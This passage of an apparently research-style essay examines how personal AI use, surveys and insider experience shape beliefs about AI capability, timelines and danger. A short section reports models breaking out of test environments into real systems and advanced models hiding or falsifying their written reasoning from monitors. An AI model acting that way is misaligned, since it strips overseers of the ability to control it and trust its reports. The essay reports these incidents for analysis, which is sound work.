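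Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that half of the comparison group consider a loss of control likely, and that using an agent lowers this share by five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. For 50% and 45%, that is about 1,560. But some people would never open the agent, and some in the comparison group would buy their own. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the difference in use between the groups was at least 60 points rather than 100. With a difference of 60 points, an effect of five points on people who actually use an agent would shrink to three points between the groups as a whole, and each group would need about 4,350 people. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce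 that number somewhat.

Researchers should still compare the full groups, including people who ignored their instructions. Dropping everyone who didn't use the agent would bring back the selection effect. Instead, they can divide the three-point difference by 0.6, the difference in use, to recover the five-point effect. This assumes that being offered an agent changes people's views only by getting them to use it.

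Testing whether the articles strengthen the effect of experience is harder. With about 8,700 people, the trial could reliably detect such an effect only if the agent's effect differed by around six points between people who got the article about AI and people who got the other one. Detecting a three-point difference would take four times as many people.

Even a trial this large could not show how people react to serious harm. Researchers can't ethically arrange for an agent to empty someone's bank account, and too few participants would suffer anything like it by accident. The nearest substitute would be to survey the same large group of people every few months, so that when an AI system seriously harms some of them, researchers know what they believed beforehand.

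## How do people judge what AI can do, and how soon, from their own use?

People who judge AI by their own use generalize from a small number of answers, and they tend to assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI. One silly mistake can therefore lower their opinion of everything else it does. Their conclusions also depend on which system they use and what they ask it to do. Researchers know much less about how personal use affects when people expect advanced AI to arrive, because surveys on that topic have seldom included questions about how people use AI.

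Someone who bases a timeline for advanced AI on their own use has to choose what to ask, judge whether the answer is good, work out what it implies about other tasks, and guess how quickly AI will improve. An early mistake affects every later step. For example, an accountant who only asks a chatbot for help with emails never finds out whether it could sort out a ledger. Most experiments have studied the third step, in which people use AI's performance on one task to judge how it would do on others.

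### From one answer to a general opinion

Suppose a user thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong chatbot to get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak one to get 80% and 20%. Before trying it, she therefore gives it a 40% chance of solving a hard problem. After one answer, Bayes' rule gives these revised estimates:

| What she sees first | Chance that the chatbot is strong | Chance that it will solve a hard problem next |
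|---|---|---|
| Hard question, right answer | 75% | 50% |
| Easy question, right answer | 55% | 42% |
| Hard question, wrong answer | 33% | 33% |
| Easy question, wrong answer | 9% | 24% |

A right answer to an easy question barely raises a user's opinion of a chatbot, because she expects that even a weak one would probably get it right. A wrong answer lowers her opinion much more, because she expects a strong chatbot to almost never give one. This is a sensible way to judge people, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus. But it can mislead her about AI if the system's mistakes have little to do with what people find difficult.

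In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) called this way of reasoning about AI "human projection" and found that people do it even when it misleads them. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, while adults recruited online averaged 67%. ChatGPT did no better on the problems that people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

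Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a problem. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, predictions fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants expected a problem's difficulty for humans to affect ChatGPT less than it affects people, but they still greatly overestimated the effect. As in the worked example, a failure on a problem that people find easy lowered their confidence more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it more than a success on an easy one.

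Feedback only partly corrected this. In another experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants ended up with that policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Many participants seem to have concluded that an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones.

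Dreyfuss and Raux found the same habit outside mathematics, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes, all of them useless as answers. Some parents saw understandable mistakes, which a person might have made, and others saw strange ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who had seen understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. The chatbot was highly accurate, so the strange mistakes were a poor guide to its quality.

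In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of test, in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, didn't affect what people expected of the model in arithmetic.

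Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a statistical model on the judgements and applied it to 10,000 random pairs. The predicted chance of a revised estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately collected pairs that were likely to change minds. The difference fits earlier research on automation, which found that users give visible failures too much weight relative to successes, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

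People can also trust AI too much. If a wrong answer costs α times as much as a right one is worth, it makes sense to rely on a model only when the chance of a right answer is at least

α / (1 + α).

When a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, this threshold is 50%. When a mistake does 99 times as much harm, it is 99%. Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's predicted expectations matched the performance of eight language models. GPT-4, the most capable, had the best match at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold, although all eight scores were close together at 99%. A few impressive answers can evidently make people confident about questions that a model will get wrong. In one case, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

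These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the models' success rates don't show how well AI performs in 2026. The findings about human judgement should remain valid for longer, provided AI is still much better at some tasks than at others that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, and notes that a small change in wording can turn success into failure. According to a research summary in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people tend to decide that a language model either can or can't do something, and those who encounter its weaknesses early later underestimate it.

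*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a newer experiment in which mistakes on easy and hard tasks had different effects on what people expected of the AI, but not significantly different effects on how much they relied on it. So a silly mistake may change what someone says about AI more than what they do with it. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes people who tested an AI partner on obvious moves before relying on it, and who judged it by the whole interaction. A user who keeps testing a system this way could correct a mistaken first impression, but someone who gives up after a foolish answer won't.

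### Do users see a mind in a chatbot?

Most Americans doubt that today's chatbots have minds, and it is not clear that frequent users are any different. This matters for how near advanced AI feels because many people think AI will need a mind before it can do some kinds of work. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about "subjective experience", which means perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. Most of the public thought that AI would need it to match people as therapists, judges or authors of complex books. Most of the researchers didn't think so for any of the abilities in the survey. Someone who sees no mind in a chatbot may therefore think AI judges are far off, even if an AI system could do the work without a mind.

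The typical member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience and a 30% chance that one would by 2034. The researchers' figures were 1% and 25%. Of the public, 59% thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. If using chatbots led people to see minds in them, it could make the abilities and dangers of advanced AI feel closer.

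Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people may attribute more of a mind to AI as they use it more and as it becomes more human-like. A single survey can't show whether that happens. Any link between frequent use and believing that chatbots have minds would also be hard to interpret, because people who already think of a chatbot as a companion have more reason to talk to it every day.

People's beliefs can also change without any use. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much such models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion group averaged 2.76 and the others 2.40. A second experiment with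 604 people confirmed the effect, but it is small, and even the companion group mostly doubted that chatbots have minds.

Overall, the videos did not change how much people relied on a chatbot's answers to factual questions. But the "black box" experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux suggests that a human-like manner can affect how people generalize. Giving a chatbot a name and a friendly voice may encourage users to expect human strengths and weaknesses, and then to draw the wrong conclusion from its mistakes.

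### Karpathy's two groups

People who disagree about AI have often used quite different systems. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, described two groups who were talking past each other, in an argument summarized by The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, and silly mistakes had shaped their opinion of AI. The other used the latest models as agents for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, and could watch them reorganize an entire code base or search for security flaws by themselves.

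On this account, both groups may be right about what they have seen. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) adds that many people don't realize the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. When users asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. People expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one, so someone who hears it answer an easy question badly may think less of AI in general, including agents they have never used.

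Karpathy gives two reasons why technical users have seen the most progress. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the result, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly. No such test exists for whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Companies also earn more from technical work for business customers, so they put more effort into it. Even someone who pays for a frontier model may therefore notice little change from one year to the next if they use it to plan holidays.

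Karpathy knows the technology well and his observation is plausible, but he did not survey anyone. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to buy an expensive subscription. Programmers also differ from other people in income, education and social circles.

Surveys so far mainly show how small the technical group is. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites a survey of 1,260 social scientists, published by Anthropic, in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The share of the general public using such agents is probably much lower. Most daily users may therefore be using AI for ordinary tasks, which could help explain why Gallup found them so much more likely than non-users to consider AI just the latest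 in a long line of advances.

A direct test would compare beliefs about the arrival of advanced AI between people with and without paid access, or between people who use agents and people who use only chatbots. No published survey seems to have done this.

Individual accounts can at least show what it is like to move from one group to the other. In *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, seewoo5 (2026), a mathematics student at Berkeley, describes using ChatGPT mostly to correct grammar until a symposium in 2025, where about 35 mathematicians tried research-level problems on expensive versions of it. By March 2026, the student's "naive expectation" was that AI might produce work at the level of many PhD theses by 2030. The symposium may have contributed to that forecast, but so may a year of news about AI and mathematics.

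### Surprise and habituation

When people use AI regularly, a new ability can surprise them and make further progress seem likely, but over time that ability can come to seem ordinary. Programmers' accounts from late 2025 onward describe the surprise particularly well.

In October 2025 Karpathy thought agents were about a decade away from working like an employee or an intern. He had also found coding agents unhelpful for one of his own projects. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Willison, who had placed the change in November, called it an "inflection point" at which slightly better models could suddenly handle much harder problems.

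A gradual improvement can feel sudden because users mostly notice whether a whole task succeeds. Suppose a programming task has 20 steps that must all go right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 12% of attempts (0.90^20). At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Someone who tried the agent on the whole task at 90% and again at 99% would see a useless tool become a useful one, while someone who gave it only one step at a time might not notice the difference.

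AI can greatly change how people work without any single moment of surprise. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) describes programming for almost four decades before writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, without realizing at the time that it was the last. AI has written Fowler's code since then, a change as large as any in these accounts.

Habituation is harder to document than surprise, because people rarely write articles about no longer being impressed by something. The best evidence may still be Noy and Zhang's experiment, in which excitement and concern about ChatGPT both faded within weeks while people kept using it. By June 2026 Karpathy was describing working software that "comes out on a tap", which is how people talk about something they expect to have. But he was still excited, and his own demand for software was growing. He listed things one could now ask for,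 including giant research projects.

Whether people keep being surprised by AI or get used to it may depend on whether they keep giving it harder tasks. Willison recommends an account by Max Woolf, a skeptic about coding agents who gave them a series of increasingly ambitious projects. Woolf began with simple programs that collected information about YouTube videos and eventually tried to recreate a major machine-learning library in another programming language. A user like Woolf keeps finding the technology's limits and can see them move, unlike someone who only uses it to write polite emails. If this is right, the gap between Karpathy's two groups should widen over time, even if everyone uses AI equally often.

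Opinions also go out of date quickly. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison estimates that the best model changed five times in November 2025 alone. A year later he published an article called "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months". But these programmers are not typical. They write about AI in public, and people who tried an agent and were unimpressed are less likely to do that. The large developer survey that found falling trust in AI came out before the change these programmers describe, so it can't show whether most programmers shared their surprise.

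### The mathematicians' survey

Mathematicians have had to adjust even more. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) admitted that its writer's opinion from only months earlier, that AI had yet to prove a new theorem, was already out of date. It also quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model having a genuinely new idea. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the leading mathematician Terence Tao publicly estimated that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050. A month later, an Anthropic mathematician working with the AI model Claude announced a proof.

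Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems on October 6, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

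Many respondents used AI without liking it. DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used it for research did not enjoy it, and that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription. More than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research because of AI. Many of these people fit Karpathy's definition of the technical group, and they still take AI very seriously.

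In the free responses, two mathematicians drew opposite conclusions from their own use. One asked an AI system to prove a lemma, a minor result needed for a larger proof. The system was right that the lemma was true, but it gave a faulty proof and failed to produce the citations it had mentioned. The mathematician called the attempt a waste of time and money. For the other, AI's usefulness was a reason to think that stronger AI was near. This mathematician could now work on several projects at once and spend more time on the big picture, but felt that AI might take over even that part of the job within a year, and wrote, "I am much more pessimistic about the future".

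The survey can't show that using AI caused the gloom, because people who avoided AI were also discouraged. One PhD student who did not use it found it "incredibly demotivating", partly because students who used it had more publications. Another non-user had become afraid to discuss unfinished work in case somebody gave the problem to an AI system. Respondents had also heard the same news. While the survey was being prepared, for example, an AI-generated solution was announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Brandenberger and colleagues published totals for the whole sample and did not compare heavy users with non-users.

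Worried people may also have been more likely to answer the survey, which spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth. Its organizers call it an "informal temperature check" rather than rigorous research. The question about staying in academic mathematics did not mention AI, although it followed one that did. Someone might plan to leave because they expect universities to cut jobs, without having any view on when AI will match people at most intellectual work.

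Job security probably also affects how people feel about AI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations in the summer of 2026 with more than 20 mathematicians, from new graduate students to prominent professors, many of whom were optimistic. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone later in their career, and has used it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams. Baker also fears that it could irreversibly destroy things mathematicians ought to protect. A professor and a student could therefore agree about how powerful AI is and how soon it will improve, but differ greatly in how threatened they feel.

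### Use and timelines

The most detailed survey of when the public expects advanced AI suggests that people disagree more about whether human-level AI will ever come than about when. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of Swedish adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. The researchers asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and whether it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control.

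| Expected arrival | AI that does all jobs as well as people | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

Most of the Swedish respondents (72%) said human-level AI would never arrive. Among the minority who expected it, nearly half thought it would come within ten years and about a fifth thought it would take more than 20. Few respondents therefore gave the answer reported in the study's abstract, which says they placed human-level AI more than 20 years away. An average date for the minority would also be a poor summary of Swedish opinion, because it would leave out everyone who answered "never".

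The wording of the Swedish question may have encouraged that answer. Fors Connolly and colleagues point to a 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation such as nursing or preaching may bring to mind someone people wouldn't want to replace. The Swedish question was closer to the one about occupations.

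Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI but did not measure how often they used it. These ratings were almost unrelated to when people expected AI to do all jobs. People who rated their knowledge higher expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, but knowledge accounted for only about 2% of the variation in those dates. Self-rated knowledge was more closely related to whether people expected AI to matter. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable had nearly three times the odds of being in a broadly optimistic group rather than a small skeptical one, whose members expected neither great benefits nor great harm.

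Knowledge of AI is a poor proxy for use, since the two were barely correlated in the Bryson Gillette poll. The Swedish answers also predate the agents that surprised programmers in late 2025. No published survey seems to compare when frequent users and non-users expect human-level AI, so it is unknown whether daily use makes it feel nearer or further away.

How often people use AI probably doesn't have much effect by itself on how soon they expect advanced AI, partly because a timeline depends on how fast AI is improving as well as how good it is now. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2024 knows roughly how good it was then, but has to rely on news or guesswork to judge how much it has improved since. A daily user who sticks to easy tasks is in nearly the same position. Even people who see progress in their own use have to decide whether it will continue.

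## Why do people inside AI companies feel the danger as nearer than the public does?

Many people who work at companies developing the most capable AI models expect AI to become dangerous within a few years. The best-supported explanation is that they have watched AI speed up the work of building better AI, which most other people can only read about. Most Americans are also concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so the two groups seem to differ mainly in how soon they expect the danger and how high they rank it among other problems.

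### What insiders have said

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

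Fortune (2026) describes the requested tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, so people could sign without thinking the danger was close. The signers' comments, copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), vary widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, but thought it could become so over the next couple of years. Michael Tontchev, a safety engineer at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and doubted that people would be ready to control it. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

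By November, some insiders were more alarmed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

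Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In September, Hubinger wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", Mills reports. According to a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hubinger also personally puts the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considers current models low-risk.

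This evidence doesn't show what a typical employee thinks. People who disagreed with the July statement had no reason to sign it, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. The companies were also unevenly represented. Of the signatories on akrolsmir's list, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, but only 191 at Google, a far larger company.

Surveys of company staff have mostly asked about productivity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for a third party to survey or interview staff instead. No published survey seems to have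 asked a representative sample of insiders when they expect advanced AI or how dangerous they think it will be.

### Worry, timing or priority?

The public is also worried. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In the same poll, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down. Most Americans therefore wanted more than the July signatories, who had asked only for the means to slow down.

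The poll question about survival didn't include a date or a probability. Someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster in the next century could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", and so could someone who sees a 20% chance in the next five years. Hubinger's estimate is more informative because it includes a probability and a time limit.

In the same poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves, while the insiders who spoke to Mills were mainly afraid of losing control of the models. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the public also split by party, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious.

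Some evidence suggests that AI experts expect faster progress than the public does. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks both groups to predict specific developments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes 68 of these forecasts. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time, and when they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The experts' median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public.

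These experts are a broader group than insiders, so their forecasts only suggest what a survey of company staff would find. The Swedish survey in which most people thought human-level AI would never arrive also suggests that the public expects advanced AI later than experts do. Before ChatGPT, however, Americans expected highly capable machines sooner than experts did.

The clearest gap between insiders and the public may be in how much priority they give the danger. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, February 2026) described the business and technology worlds as obsessed with the subject, while it hardly registered in the White House and Congress. AI later became a central issue in the midterm elections, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes this to worries about electricity bills and jobs. Voters can tell pollsters they are very concerned about human survival and still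 choose a candidate because of their power bills.

A few insiders have changed their lives because of the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) quotes his claim that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability that improves itself. Many other worried insiders have stayed, but this doesn't show that the danger feels distant to them, because some may think they can do more good from inside.

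### Why AI experts in general are a different group

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't by itself make people pessimistic. In a Pew Research Center comparison published in 2025, 73% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of American adults. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. According to Stanford HAI, Pew counted people as experts if they had written for or presented at AI conferences and their work related to AI. Pew surveyed them in 2024, before coding agents became reliable enough to surprise programmers.

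These results don't necessarily conflict with the insiders' statements. An Anthropic employee might agree that AI will improve medicine and also think it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Several July signatories expected great benefits from AI.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for four of those statements.

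| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce human-level AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

"Human-level AI" in the table stands for Field's stricter term, AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The industry staff were about as relaxed as the academics, while the safety researchers were far more worried and more likely to think that existing methods were enough. Working in the AI industry therefore did not by itself make people feel the danger was near.

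Only about 10% of the people Field contacted for the survey replied, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers and 18 industry staff. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship program, and "industry" covered any AI company, including ones that don't develop the strongest models. Even so, a two-point difference on a five-point scale is large and suggests that "insider" may be too broad a category. Someone who tests a new model for dangerous behavior could feel very differently about it than a colleague who sells subscriptions to it.

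### Earlier access to stronger models

Insiders can use models that nobody else can. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used an unreleased system heavily for coding and other work, although the company had no plans to sell it. Mills says that by November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked their researchers. This difference in access resembles the one between Karpathy's two groups of users, but outsiders can't get the unreleased models by buying a better subscription.

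Early access to models probably explains some of the gap in timing, mostly by giving insiders a head start. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, its staff learn what it can do six months before everyone else. A six-month lead can't explain why one person expects advanced AI in three years and another expects it in 30. Hadfield's comment also shows that someone at Anthropic could think the current pace was not yet dangerous.

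### Seeing how fast it improves

Beliefs about the speed of progress can matter much more than a head start. Suppose that, at the old rate of progress, advanced AI is eight years away from today's public models, and an insider can use a model one year ahead of those.

| Person | Progress still needed, in years at the old rate | Expected rate of progress | Years until advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
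| Outsider | 8 | Old rate | 8 |
| Insider | 7 | Old rate | 7 |
| Insider | 7 | Twice the old rate | 3.5 |
| Insider | 7 | Twice the old rate now, then doubling every year | 1.8 |

In the last row, the amount of progress made after *t* years is

2 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2,

which reaches 7 after about 1.8 years. Access to a better model brings the date forward by just one year in this example, while believing that progress has doubled in speed brings it forward by another three and a half. An insider who also expects the acceleration to continue will think advanced AI is very close.

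Insiders are well placed to notice acceleration because they see one model after another, including versions that never go on sale. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google with ten years of experience in AI, wrote in a comment on the July statement that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated the speed of progress should expect it to exceed their next prediction too.

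But even people who see the trend closely can interpret it in different ways. If progress soon slows again, the outsider in the first row of the table has not made a mistake. Most outsiders also have little evidence to judge the trend by.

### When AI takes over part of the work of building AI

Many insiders have watched AI take over part of their own jobs. By July 2026, Alex Cloud of Anthropic no longer wrote code, but gave high-level instructions to Claude, the company's AI model, and let it run experiments. Cloud described writing code a year earlier and asking Claude for suggestions. Nicholas Joseph, who leads an early stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

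Other workers have had similar experiences but learned different things from them. For the professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment, watching ChatGPT do a familiar task was a sign of what might happen to their own occupations. When an AI researcher sees AI run a good experiment, it is evidence of how soon everyone might face better AI, because companies develop AI partly by running experiments.

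People can easily overestimate how much AI helps, though. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

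METR's later investigation of Anthropic relied less on people's impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

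The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. AI also could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

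Outsiders can't fully check the result. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

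Some outsiders moved closer to the insiders' view after reading METR's findings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was speeding up research much more than expected, and moved towards expecting AI that can do all AI research by itself sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that many others shortened their timelines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the confidential evidence.

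A report about Anthropic's data changed the minds of these three outside writers, which suggests that better information explains part of the gap. The report shouldn't have had that effect if insiders were alarmed only because of the kind of people they are or the people they spend time with. But all three writers were already following AI closely, and a typical voter might find a chart of test scores much less alarming.

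### Knowledge of incidents

Insiders also know more about AI systems that have misbehaved. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing one source, that one such incident began a broader shift in thinking inside the companies.

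The public also heard about these events, and most respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll, which came after warnings about "rogue" agents, were concerned. Insiders may differ from the public more in how they interpret the incidents. An outsider may see a security failure that the company has since fixed, while a safety researcher may see a sign that control is getting harder, because the methods for supervising models are also becoming less reliable. Researchers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

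Insiders who see a break-out as part of a pattern are linking one event to a larger threat, as the flood victims who blamed climate change did. Whether or not they are right, these insiders will probably feel more threatened by future AI.

Recent incidents could also make insiders too worried, as in the overreaction Weber predicted. If the alarm inside AI companies came mainly from the incidents of summer 2026, it should fade after a long quiet period. These incidents can't be the whole explanation, because insiders were already warning of the danger in February.

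### Colleagues who share the worry

Mutz thought people often fail to connect their own experience to a wider problem. At an AI company, colleagues can make that connection, because someone who sees an agent do something impressive may sit next to a person who has spent years thinking about what such systems will be able to do in 2028.

The same conversations could make people too confident. If ten researchers are worried because they all saw the same alarming test result, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the test itself. But someone who hears the worry from all ten may treat it as ten separate reasons to be afraid.

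Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is, and accounts of who worries most seem to conflict. Fortune (2026) quotes a claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But employees of several companies told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Both could be true if senior researchers worry more than executives do.

### Who takes the job, and who leaves

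Some insiders took their jobs because they were already worried about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity. It therefore probably attracts people who already take the dangers seriously, which may be one reason nearly half of the July signatories came from there. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote of choosing a career in AI safety out of a belief that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly.

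Selection also happens when people leave. Coxon's resignation removed one very worried person from Anthropic, and each departure for the same reason lowers the average level of worry among the remaining staff. People who come to think the dangers are exaggerated have less reason to leave, since the work is interesting and well paid.

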